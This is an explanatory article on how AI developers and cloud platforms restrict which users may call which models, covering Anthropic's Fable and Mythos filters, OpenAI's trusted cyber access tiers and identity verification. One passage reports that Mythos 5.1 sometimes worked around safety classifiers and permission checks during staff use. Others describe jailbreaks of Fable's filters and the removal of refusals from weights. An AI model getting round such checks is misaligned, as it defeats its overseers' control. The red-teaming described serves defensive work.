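# Access control over which AI model a person or agent may call

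## What it means to control who may call a model

Access control over AI models means deciding which people and programs may send requests to a particular model. AI developers, the cloud companies that host their models, employers and governments all make such decisions, mostly because they believe the most capable or least restricted models should be available only to vetted users. A rule that lets only some callers send requests to a model is called a model gate. Gates are possible because most people who use a large model don't have a copy of it. They send text over a network to a company's computers, which run the model and send back an answer, and someone can refuse the request at several points along the way.

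### One request, from the keyboard to the weights

Suppose a security engineer at a bank wants a model to look for weaknesses in the bank's own software. The engineer may type the request by hand, or a program may send it every night. Either way it carries some text, a credential and the name of a model. The name is the model identity, the label under which a company offers a model. Two labels can lead to the same weights, the learned numbers that make up a model; whoever holds the weights can run the model without the developer. The credential is often an API key, a secret string that lets whoever holds it call a model on an account's behalf. (An API, or application programming interface, is the channel through which programs use a service.)

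The bank can refuse first, because it owns the account, hands out the keys and can take them back. Google Cloud lets a customer's administrators switch off particular models, or deny staff permission to accept the extra terms that come with the most advanced ones. An employer may also restrict a model for reasons other than misuse. According to Reuters' *Microsoft limits employee use of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 over data retention* (2026), citing The Verge, Microsoft limited its employees' use of that model because the developer, Anthropic, had introduced new data retention requirements.

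The cloud platform comes next. In this example it is Amazon Bedrock, through which Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells access to models from several developers. Its identity and access management (IAM) system identifies the principal, meaning the person, role or program behind the credential, and checks whether that principal may perform this action on this model. A caller who passes this check can still be refused on another condition, such as the one described in AWS's *Data retention*. Fable 5 is open only to accounts that allow Amazon to keep prompts and answers for up to 30 days and to have people review them. Bedrock uses the project's retention setting if there is one, then the account's, then the model's default. If that setting permits less retention than the model requires, the request returns an error. The bank's central administrators can also forbid every account in the organization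 to loosen the setting, whatever permissions a single engineer has. Anthropic, the bank and Amazon therefore all contributed to the error message, since Anthropic made human review a condition of access, the bank chose its retention setting, and Amazon compared the two.

A request that gets through all this reaches the endpoint, the network address where the model answers, and then the weights behind it. The developer can still refuse the request here, because it trained the model to decline some requests and may have added filters. Its other options depend on how the request arrives. If the bank calls the developer directly, the developer sees the account and the text. On Bedrock it loses that view, because models run in accounts that their developers cannot enter, as AWS explains in *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. This can lead a developer to restrict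 access. OpenAI warned in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it may limit its more permissive models for customers who come through third-party platforms, and for uses with zero data retention, where the developer keeps no copy of a customer's prompts and responses.

A government is not on this path, but it can give orders to the companies that are. On June 9, 2026, GitHub (2026), Microsoft's platform for programmers, announced that its Copilot assistant offered Fable 5. Three days later, after an announcement by Anthropic, GitHub suspended the model for all users. JetStream Security's *AI Advisory* quotes Anthropic as saying that a government order meant it had to "abruptly disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all our customers". The engineer at the bank would have lost Fable that day, though nobody had judged the engineer, the bank or the request. The models have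 since returned.

### Calling, answering and holding

An engineer may have permission to call a model and still get a refusal from it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of twenty ways to govern AI models in use, distinguishes access control, which admits or rejects a customer, from output filtering, which inspects what the model produces and blocks some of it. Ansari rated both against twelve adversaries, one for each combination of three capability levels and four roles (the model's developer, the company that deploys it, the end user, and someone who retrains or builds on it). Access control was adequate against three of the twelve, partly adequate against two, inadequate against one, and not applicable to the other six. Output filtering had some bearing on all twelve, but it was adequate against only two and inadequate against five. These ratings are a researcher's judgments,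 not measurements, but they suggest why a developer would want both methods, since access control doesn't apply when the threat is not a customer, and output filtering applies more widely but is often weak.

A platform can know which account is calling a model but almost nothing about the person using it. The four vendors that Ansari examined (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and AWS) all authenticate accounts and can trace requests back to them. Ansari notes that this falls short of full know-your-customer (KYC) checks, a practice borrowed from banking that establishes who a customer is, what they intend and how they behave afterward.

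Controlling who may call a model does not restrict anyone who already has its weights. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, classify protection of weights against theft as a "containment measure" and safeguards against misuse as "deployment measures". A model gate is a deployment measure that depends on containment. Once somebody downloads a copy, according to Toh and Jain (2026) in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, the developer can no longer monitor its use, limit the rate of requests, revoke access, update the safeguards, investigate abuse or withdraw the model. Teaching the model to refuse is a poor substitute, as Toh and Jain cite researchers who undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download and run), for under $200 of computing.

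Companies often link who may call a model to what the model will answer. A trusted access program is a developer's scheme for giving vetted users a more capable or less restricted model. An access tier is a level of permission with its own entry requirements and its own models or safeguard configuration. A safeguard configuration is the set of filters, refusals and monitoring that a developer puts around the model's weights for a given group of users. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4, to refuse fewer security requests, and offers it only to customers in the highest tiers of its program.

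### The argument for restricting by caller

The safety case for model gates has four steps:

1. Some abilities are dangerous in some hands and useful in others.
2. A developer that hosts a model can withhold it.
3. Who the caller is predicts misuse better than the wording of the request.
4. So the developer should restrict the model by caller.

The claim about identity matters most, and *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) defends it most clearly. Its example is a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognize. A vaccine researcher could ask this for ordinary reasons, and someone who wants a virus to escape the immune system could ask it in the same words. A filter that checks only the question can't distinguish between them, so its choice is arbitrary. Refusing fails the researcher, but answering lets an attacker break a plainly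 harmful project into a series of such questions and get each one answered. Checking the rest of the conversation helps little, since the attacker writes that too. Wybitul therefore wants evidence from outside the conversation, such as an identity check, an institutional affiliation, or a biosafety certificate. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) makes the same point about software, where the request "find vulnerabilities in my code" can lead to a patch or to a break-in.

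A developer can require verification only for answers that it would otherwise refuse to everyone. Wybitul calls this a strict improvement, since honest users gain an option and lose nothing. For safety, that holds only if the vetting stops nearly all adversaries, because a fraud who gets through receives answers that nobody could get before. Alternatively, the developer can require verification for answers that it gives freely today, which takes time and effort from every honest user with a sensitive question. Wybitul thinks this burden is small in biology. Wybitul estimates that even a crude system that required verification for every question about pathogens would affect 0.85 percent of queries, and commercial identity checks cost under $2 a user.

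Wybitul's paper is a conceptual proposal and doesn't count how often verified and unverified users misuse a model. The claim that identity predicts misuse is plausible when the credential is hard to get and closely related to the dangerous work, such as a government certificate for handling pathogens, but weaker when the credential is a passport. Wybitul expects simple identity checks mainly to deter some people and leave a trail for investigators. These are useful effects, but they don't establish what the caller intends to do.

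The four steps also depend on unstated premises, which cause most of the problems with model gates. One is that withholding the model withholds the ability. Denying access only removes the model's counterfactual uplift, the extra help a user gets from it beyond what they could get without it, and this is small where good substitutes exist. OpenAI acknowledged this when it launched its program, saying it expected many cyber-capable models, including open-weight ones, to be broadly available soon. It took this as a reason to get its own models to defenders first, which is an argument for giving defenders a head start rather than for keeping attackers out.

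The argument also assumes that whoever uses an account is the customer the developer vetted. But an API key works for anyone who holds it, so a thief can use a stolen key, and a proxy reseller can pass other people's requests to a model through accounts it controls. The argument further assumes that an ability stays where the developer hosts it, but a thief may take the weights, and a customer with permission to use the model may practice distillation, which means training another model on the answers so that it acquires some of the same abilities. Finally, the vetting has to be accurate. A vetter may admit an impostor with a convincing affiliation, or turn away a real virologist from a country where the required certificate does not exist, a difficulty that Wybitul acknowledges.

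### From withheld weights to checked identities

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but released only a much smaller version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) cited the fear that the full model would be used to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale. OpenAI admitted that other researchers could reproduce the full model, but hoped to gain time for discussion. In May it adopted what it called staged release, publishing larger versions one after another so that people could study each, while sharing the largest with selected partners. Four sizes came out over nine months, according to Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Staged release delayed public access to each version, then gave it to everyone at once, for any purpose. Staging can also fail early. Stability AI first offered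 its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

In June 2020, OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private and let approved customers send requests to the model through an API. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons: the service would bring in money, the models were too large and expensive for most firms to run themselves, and a company can respond to misuse of a model it hosts but cannot take back one it has published. Access began as a private beta, and staff reviewed each product built on the model before it went live, asking how open-ended and risky it was and who would use it. In November 2021, OpenAI dropped the waitlist, crediting better safeguards, but still accepted sign-ups only from supported countries (OpenAI, 2021).

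*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) named the practice and gave a theory of it. A model is both information that people can copy and a tool that they can use without having a copy. Shevlane argued that a developer who controls only the information cannot separate good uses from bad. Microsoft researchers had tried to do this with DialoGPT, a chatbot that they published without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users couldn't generate text with it unless they found substitute code online, and then they could use it without restriction. Structured access instead combines "use controls", which limit who may use the tool and for what, with controls on modification and reproduction, since a user who can alter or rebuild the model can remove the use controls. GPT-3 meets this definition, but GPT-2 does not. Shevlane also listed training a new model on the outputs of an old one as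 a threat, and suggested limiting it with query quotas.

Shevlane also addressed the objection that controlling access centralizes power in the developers. Shevlane replied that publishing weights lets each user use the technology but gives them no say over how others use it, and that sharing that power would require governments or independent bodies to set the terms of access. This is a good reply in principle, but it does not describe what later happened at OpenAI. In 2026 the company wrote that it did not want to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves" and promised objective criteria, but it still chose the criteria itself.

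By then, identity checks had replaced the waitlist. OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot in February 2026, with an invitation-only route for security teams that needed more permissive models. In April it set out to expand the program to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. It also added tiers in which higher levels of verification unlock "more powerful capabilities" (Axios, *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*, 2026). OpenAI first gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to a limited group of vetted security vendors, organizations and researchers.

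## Choosing what to restrict: a model, an ability or a set of safeguards

A developer that has verified its users still has to decide what to give them that other people don't get. It can reserve a whole model for verified users, let anyone call the model but filter what it does on dangerous subjects for everyone else, or train a separate version for verified users that refuses less. Anthropic and OpenAI used all three designs in 2026. The designs differ in what an outsider has to bypass and in how much they limit ordinary users.

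### Deciding that a model needs restricting

Large AI developers publish capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they promise stronger precautions. OpenAI classified GPT-5.4 as "high" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous abilities. OpenAI still released the model broadly because it judged that its safeguards reduced the risk enough, and it kept tighter limits for models it had deliberately made more permissive.

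Anthropic's restrictions don't follow its thresholds closely either. On its cybersecurity scale, a Tier 1 model gives useful help with known attack techniques but needs people to carry out a large operation, while a Tier 2 model runs whole operations alone and invents new methods. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 places both models in Tier 1, but the company still added filters for the public because the test results were so strong. In biology, it judged that the models had reached CB-1, the threshold at which a model can help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, but not CB-2, at which a model can replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

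These are judgments, and outsiders can't easily check them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the documents for the next version, called the assessments "a function of vibes", because Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides how it feels about them. In one biology exercise, graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the participants' work without Mythos 5.2, compared with 8.4 days for another Anthropic model, Opus 5.5, but no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed that the model fell short of CB-2, but asked what number would have reached it. Unless Anthropic answers that, outsiders can't tell whether it restricted a model too late.

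Before release, only staff and invited testers may call a model, and the version they use may be the least protected one. Anthropic keeps a "helpful-only" version without any safeguards, and lets some outside evaluators test models that have had no training in harmlessness. Its staff used Mythos 5.1 extensively in their daily work. In under 0.01 percent of the outputs monitored during that use, the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, or started helper programs with those checks switched off. Anthropic concluded that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no separate goal. Even so, restricting a model to staff does not control how it carries out a permitted request.

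### Withholding the whole model

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to about 50 organizations that defend computer systems or maintain critical software, under an arrangement called Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, it later added about 150 organizations in over fifteen countries, bringing the total to about 200 in June.

Restricting the model itself is the strongest of the three designs against outsiders, who can't prompt the model at all without a member's credentials or a copy of the weights. The developer also doesn't need to define dangerous requests in advance, which helps when it has only just found out what a model can do. Anthropic said in April that it hoped to offer the same level of ability to everyone once it had good enough safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic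 did so in under three months. Glasswing therefore partly served to give Anthropic time to build filters.

Restricting a whole model denies people outside the project all of its abilities, including those that nobody considers dangerous. Anthropic's tests of the successor model showed large gains in ordinary programming, financial analysis and reading scientific figures. A company that wanted only to modernize old software had to do without Mythos Preview because the same model could break into a network. The restriction also excluded many legitimate defenders, since the 200 organizations with access are a small fraction of those that have software to protect.

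### One set of weights under two names

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one new model under two names. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, and Glasswing members could use Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights but lacks Fable's cybersecurity filters.

When a user sends Fable a request, separate AI systems called classifiers check it for signs of cybersecurity work, biology or chemistry, or distillation. If they flag the request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice about the switch. Anthropic described the cybersecurity check in more detail when it released version 5.1. A probe screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activations (the numbers that the network computes as it processes text). It passes anything related to cybersecurity to a second classifier, a language model, which decides whether to block the conversation, partly based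 on the probe's result.

An answer from Opus is more useful to an honest user than a refusal. It also means that the filter limits an ability to Opus's level without removing it. Anthropic's classifiers fired on all of the company's cybersecurity capability tests, so the company concluded that Fable 5.1 performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on such tasks. The gate withholds the difference in ability between Mythos and Opus from the public.

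That difference is large for some tasks and close to zero for others. In 250 attempts to write a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) for known flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos 5.1 succeeded 245 times and Opus 5, a newer model than the fallback, succeeded 131 times. But when Anthropic had both models look for flaws in open-source software, Mythos 5.1 found something in 78.7 percent of trials and Opus 5 in 79.4 percent. A filter therefore withholds a real advantage if it blocks exploit writing, but very little if it blocks the search for flaws in source code. Fable 5.1 allows that search but blocks it in compiled programs. Anthropic's stated reason is that people who have the source code are mostly defenders, whereas attackers more often work from compiled programs.

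The biology filter was much blunter at first. At launch, Fable sent most questions about biology and chemistry to Opus, including harmless ones. Anthropic had long blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but was no longer sure that this was enough. In its tests, Mythos-class models had outperformed specialized protein models at predicting how genetic changes affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, without specific training for the task. Such predictions are used in designing gene therapies but could also help someone design a dangerous virus. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company cut these blocks by about 85 percent in August while still barring dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. In the current version, described in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, flagged biology questions go to Opus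 5 and flagged cybersecurity questions still go to Opus 4.8. Programmers who call the model through the API have to set up the fallback themselves.

Anthropic reported at launch that the fallback occurred in under 5 percent of sessions. This is a good result for the average user, but most sessions have nothing to do with viruses or hacking, and the filter affected some users far more than others. A biologist in June would have met it constantly, while a lawyer might never have met it. The figure also counts correct and mistaken blocks together. A better measure would be the share of legitimate security and biology sessions that lose access to Fable, which can't be calculated from Anthropic's launch figure.

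Some of the filters address concerns other than weapons or hacking. The filter against distillation protects Anthropic's commercial lead as well as public safety. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 also mentions safeguards on the development of frontier language models, in a passage the company revised two days after launch. An assessment of a gate should therefore consider whose interests each filter serves.

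### What the name of a model now means

Fable and Mythos have the same abilities, and the name a customer requests determines which filters apply. People who judge a model's abilities by its name, as is usual, would therefore be misled. On a benchmark of scientific computing tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 percent and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 percent. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards activated.

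A model's name is also an imprecise label for its safeguards. At launch, Anthropic planned to give selected biologists a version of Mythos 5 with the biology filters lifted and the cybersecurity filters in place. Glasswing members had the reverse, also under the name Mythos 5. Fable 5 kept its name as its filters changed from those in place on June 9, with a stricter cybersecurity filter from July and a looser biology filter from August. Verified security teams can now also apply for fewer restrictions on Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, so two customers can request the same model by name and face different restrictions depending on their account status.

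The same weights also reach customers through products. Claude Security, which scans a company's code for flaws and suggests repairs for a person to review, runs on Mythos and is open to every customer on Anthropic's Enterprise plan. These customers can't talk to Mythos directly, so the product's design limits what they can do with it. An employer that has blocked the name "Mythos" in its cloud account may still be using the model through Claude Security. An employer that blocks Mythos but permits Fable also still allows the same weights, but with Fable's filters.

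Under Glasswing in April, an outsider could not reach the weights at all. Since June, anyone with a Fable account has been able to send requests to the same weights that Anthropic reserves for vetted users under the name Mythos. If the filters on Fable fail, careful vetting of Mythos customers achieves little, because an attacker would have no reason to apply for Mythos.

### How well the filters hold

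A jailbreak is a technique for getting past a model's safeguards, and a universal jailbreak enables a whole class of harmful behavior. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, and they found none in over 1,000 hours of testing. One outside partner sent Fable single harmful requests about cyberattacks, some using one of 30 published jailbreak techniques, and Fable complied with none of them.

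The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, got further. SC Media reported that within a few hours the institute could bypass the filters for single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two days it had extended the method to tasks with several steps, but it did not get the model to complete a long attack. The institute warned that these were interim results from a short test, and that the time taken did not measure the filters' strength relative to others. The result is still more useful to a defender than that of the bug bounty. A skilled team made quick progress before running out of time, and nobody knows how far a longer attempt would have got.

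A report by Amazon researchers raised a different question, which was whether a given bypass matters. The researchers had prompted Fable 5 into identifying several software flaws and, in one case, writing code that demonstrated an exploit. The US government learned of the report and ordered the restrictions that took the model offline in June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that many weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, the bypass gave attackers no ability they couldn't have got from other models.

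Anthropic explained that it blocks a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests around the dangerous ones, so that a minor jailbreak gets someone only into the margin. The argument is sound as far as it goes, and it explains why a count of jailbreaks is a poor measure of a filter. But the margin also makes the filter hard for outsiders to judge, because the developer can claim after the fact that any embarrassing bypass fell within it. Anthropic has proposed four criteria that would reduce this problem if outsiders applied them: how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily someone can find it.

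Anthropic's fix was a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. The company acknowledged that it would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Any widening of the safety margin interferes with the work of ordinary programmers, including people who fix security flaws.

Tests of Fable 5.1 found a weakness that a wider margin can't easily fix. One contractor spent about 74 hours and over 6,500 requests on it and never got a working exploit from Fable alone. But in four sessions, the testers reached one by combining answers that Anthropic's rules permit with the work of a less capable model, which supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have done as well unaided. That may be true for these tasks, which involved publicly known flaws. But a filter can check only the requests it receives, and their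 purpose may become clear only when someone combines the answers elsewhere. Anthropic says it probably can't prevent every universal jailbreak, and aims to make them so slow and costly that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale.

### Training a more permissive variant

GPT-5.4-Cyber has different weights from the public GPT-5.4. OpenAI made it by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on selected material. The training reduced refusals and added abilities, such as analyzing a compiled program for flaws or malicious behavior without its source code.

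OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) describes a fuller arrangement with three levels. The public gets GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards, and verified defenders get GPT-5.5 with looser filters. The difference between these two levels is much like that between Fable and Mythos. A smaller group gets GPT-5.5-Cyber, a variant trained to be more permissive. OpenAI illustrated the levels with a security flaw that was already public. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write a working demonstration of the flaw and offered defensive help, while the version for verified defenders wrote the code. That version refused to run the demonstration against a live system, but GPT-5.5-Cyber ran it.

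A separate variant has its own name, so an administrator can permit or forbid it like any other model. The developer can also study it separately, and OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to the UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to evaluate its abilities and safeguards. Finally, the developer can add specialist skills to the variant without adding them to the model everyone uses, which can't be done when all users share the same weights and only the filters differ.

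In practice OpenAI has made limited use of that last advantage. It said that GPT-5.5-Cyber was mainly more permissive than GPT-5.5, was not meant to be much more capable, and might do worse on some tests. Someone who got past the public model's safeguards would therefore have most of what the restricted variant offers. The design then has the same weak point as Fable, and OpenAI must also pay to train and maintain another model. A thief who stole the variant's weights would find its refusals already reduced, but would gain little from this because anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply remove its refusals.

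Developers could make the design stronger by leaving the dangerous ability out of the public model. Wybitul calls this option robust because users can't extract knowledge that the model lacks. But a developer would need a separate model for each combination of permissions, possibly dozens in all. It is also hard to remove a single ability from a model cleanly, and many methods hide knowledge without erasing it.

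### Restricting by subject or by tier

Wybitul proposes restricting access based on the content of the model's answer. Experts would first divide a dangerous subject into parts, such as obtaining, growing and purifying a pathogen, and using special equipment. They would assign each part a risk level based on their estimate of how often people need the knowledge for harmless and harmful purposes. Basic knowledge would stay open to all, moderately risky protocols would require an identity check, and the riskiest material would require a biosafety certificate. While the model writes, the system would compare the category of the answer with the user's credentials. If the answer clearly requires credentials the user lacks, the system could refuse. If this is unclear, it could answer and keep a closer record.

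Restricting access by subject would let a virologist unlock only virology, which a choice between Fable and Mythos does not allow. Anthropic's separate programs for security and life sciences are a crude version of this idea, with only two subjects. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers some precedent for dividing a subject this way, since it lists the precursors of controlled chemicals as well as the chemicals themselves.

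Wybitul concedes that some dangerous projects may consist entirely of knowledge that honest researchers need, which would leave no part to restrict. Sorting the answers is also difficult. A filter has to be quick, so developers tend to make it less capable than the model it monitors, and an attacker can exploit the difference. Wybitul proposes storing each restricted subject in its own module of the network. The system would check the user's permission whenever that module became active, and an attacker who kept it inactive to avoid the check would also lose access to the knowledge. Nobody had tested this idea when Wybitul proposed it. The scheme would also create records linking real names to sensitive questions, which governments or thieves might want.

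Toh and Jain would attach the gate to the system as a whole. Their Tier 1 covers learning, where anyone may use a limited model anonymously. Tier 2 covers research and development, with identity checks that tighten as ability rises. Tier 3 covers the most capable systems and admits only vetted organizations, with full records. A system gets a score from 1 to 3 on each of four scales, and its tier is the highest of them:

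T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S)

Here C is capability, A is autonomy, D is how serious the consequences are in the field where people use the system, and S combines the system's declared purpose with its safety record. A tutoring program offered to schools might score 1 for purpose and 2 for capability, but if it could start other agents on its own, it would probably score 3 for autonomy and fall in Tier 3. A second rule limits the breadth of access. The limit falls as capability, autonomy or the seriousness of the consequences increases, and rises with demonstrated safety. Toh and Jain specify only these directions, so the rule can't yet produce a number for any real system.

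Under the highest-score rule, Fable 5.2 would almost certainly fall into Tier 3, and ordinary subscribers would lose access to it. It can coordinate more than a thousand subagents, and starting subagents belongs to the top level of Toh and Jain's autonomy scale. Anthropic defends Fable on the grounds that filters make a dangerous model safe for the public, but good filters could not move it to a lower tier, because a strong safety record widens access only within a tier. Anyone who thinks the filters will eventually fail should prefer the rule, but people who trust them will see it as taking a useful programming tool from millions of people to block abilities that the filters already block.

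Toh and Jain also want independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, to assign the tiers, which developers now do themselves. That would answer part of Mowshowitz's complaint, because the company selling a model would no longer be the one judging it. The independent bodies would still have to decide where to draw the line, and Toh and Jain admit that the science of evaluating models is still young. They also accept that their scheme concentrates power and that some developers will publish the weights of powerful models regardless, so they expect it to make the spread of such models rarer and more expensive but not to end it.

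## Deciding who qualifies

Any design that gives some users more access than others needs a way to choose those users. Toh and Jain propose that independent bodies set the tiers. For now, Anthropic and OpenAI set the tiers and choose their members, using procedures like those banks use.

### Three checks from banking

A bank's know-your-customer procedure has three parts. For identification, the bank checks documents to establish who the customer is. For due diligence, it finds out what the customer does and what the account is for, so that it can rate the risk and know what ordinary use looks like. Once the account is open, the bank monitors transactions and investigates any that don't match that use.

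Identification carries over to AI models almost unchanged. Under Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, individuals show a physical government photo ID, such as a passport, and may have to take a live selfie. Anyone applying on behalf of an organization also gives its legal name, address and registration number. A contractor, Persona, collects and holds the images. Anthropic can view them through Persona's system, for example to review an appeal, but doesn't keep copies. OpenAI also sends organizations to Persona for the "Know Your Business" check described in its *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*.

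Some users don't want to hand over this data. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*, the software turns the selfie into a template of the person's facial geometry. The chat platform Discord chose Persona for age checks in February 2026, then dropped it after users objected to sharing government IDs with the company, whose backers include Peter Thiel's venture firm. Anthropic promises not to train models on the data or share it for marketing, but according to ID Tech's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona*, Anthropic doesn't disclose how long Persona keeps the data. Security researchers have more reason to worry than most people, because a hostile intelligence service would value the names, faces and passports of people who write exploits for a living. Anthropic doesn't store the images,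 so there is one less place to steal them from, but both companies use the same contractor, so one breach could expose members of both programs. Publishing a deletion date would take little effort and would limit the damage.

Due diligence is harder for AI developers to copy from banks. A bank can compare a customer's description of a business with the payments that come in. A developer starts with little more than the applicant's description of the work, so for higher levels of access it asks for evidence that other people produced, such as an accreditation or a client's reference. Anthropic tells applicants to link to sources it can check independently, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

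To allow monitoring, Anthropic requires members of its security program to let it retain their data, with exceptions for some organizations. OpenAI also rates accounts by risk, much as banks rate their customers. While preparing to release its Astra model, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model would refuse a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts the company assessed as higher risk. OpenAI also gave its monitoring systems more context on high-risk users. The rating depends partly on what an account does, so it can change after the identity check.

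### Anthropic's three levels for security work

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program had a single level of access until October 2026, when the company divided it into three. All three include the same models, among them Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5. The level determines only how far Anthropic loosens the cybersecurity safeguards, so a member still meets the biology filters. One level is for red teams, the people who attack an organization's systems with its permission to find weaknesses. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets these terms:

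| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Incident response, malware analysis, detecting attacks, confirming reported flaws | Authorized break-in tests, attack tools, exploit development | Authorized attacks on systems such as power grids; research into the most severe techniques |
| Who may apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
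| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer because of demand | None |
| Main evidence | Identity check and a description of the work | Documents showing an established team or firm | Authority to test such systems, and a list of tasks that Red Team Access can't cover |

Defense Access is easy to get. Applicants pass the identity check, describe their work and accept the terms. An organization also attests that it has basic account security. The attestation doesn't involve an inspection, but Anthropic has grounds to remove a member if it is false.

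For Red Team Access, organizations must also attest that they run background checks and control the devices their testers use. The documents they need depend on the type of organization. An in-house team must prove that its employer has a serious security program, for example with a current auditor's report. It must also confirm that someone with authority approves every test, and show its skill through certificates, published research or a redacted report. A security firm needs only one item from a short list, such as a testing accreditation or a recent CVE credit (public recognition for finding a software flaw), and the item must be in the firm's own name. Anthropic says that providing the listed documents doesn't guarantee approval.

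The company works with the US government to review every application for Specialized Access. Most operators of critical infrastructure don't qualify, because work such as defending a power grid falls under Defense Access. Some activities, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and physical damage, are off limits to everyone.

Approval at any level covers work on the member's own code, products and infrastructure. A member who wants to serve customers needs further approval for each service. In what Anthropic calls a managed service, the member's staff use the model and give the customer a finished report or repaired code. Anthropic also accepts applications for defensive products whose users can't direct the model or see its raw output. It doesn't yet accept applications for products that customers can prompt. If it did, customers whom Anthropic hadn't vetted could send requests to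 a less restricted model, and the only check on who they were would be the member's own sign-up process. As a result, small organizations can't buy a security assistant they can talk to, although they are the least likely to have experts who could join the program.

An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains why an organization might not get access. Anthropic considers the legal environment in which the organization operates and the risk that somebody will divert the capabilities or compel the organization to share its access. It is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. There is a good argument for this, since even an honest company can't refuse a government that has the legal power to take over its account. But an applicant can't change the country it is in, and a hospital in a country with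 such laws faces the same criminals as a hospital anywhere else. Anthropic doesn't name any countries, so a foreign team has to apply to find out whether it qualifies. At the top access level, the US government helps decide whether a foreign grid operator's testers get the model. Members of Project Glasswing, whom Anthropic picked earlier, move to that level without a new review for current models.

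### OpenAI's program and its claim to objectivity

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber began by checking individuals' identities automatically. In May, OpenAI announced that individuals using its most permissive models would also need phishing-resistant sign-in from June 1. Organizations could instead attest that they already had it.

In August OpenAI divided access into two tiers, Daybreak Blue for most defenders and Daybreak Red for advanced work such as developing exploits. It also told individual members to get a hardware security key, a small device holding a sign-in secret that nobody can copy off it. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, members without one go back to the standard level of access. OpenAI first gave the deadline as September 1 and later as October 1. The key makes it much harder to take over a vetted researcher's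 account through a fake sign-in page, but it doesn't affect what the researcher intends to do.

For anyone who writes exploits, only the decision about Red membership matters. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often its models completed advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 percent for ordinary users and 2.0 percent for Blue members. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which only Red members can use, completed 95.0 percent. Blue removes the filters around the model, but the model's training still leads it to refuse. The test left out the everyday defensive tasks for which OpenAI recommends Blue, so it understates what Blue members gain.

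The rules have become less favorable to individuals. In August OpenAI described both tiers, Blue and Red, as available to approved individuals and organizations. By late November, according to OpenAI, individuals could apply only for Blue, though a few had Red as an exception. Blue alone doesn't loosen the safeguards on the newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, so a verified individual without Red gets fewer refusals only on somewhat older models.

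A common objection is that a private company shouldn't decide who may defend themselves. In April, OpenAI responded by promising objective criteria. To avoid "arbitrarily deciding who gets access for legitimate use", it said it would rely on methods such as strong KYC and identity verification, and automate them over time. If a computer applies the same passport check to everyone, a lone researcher doesn't need to know anybody at OpenAI, and no manager can favor a large customer. OpenAI also states that a purchase or contract can't guarantee access.

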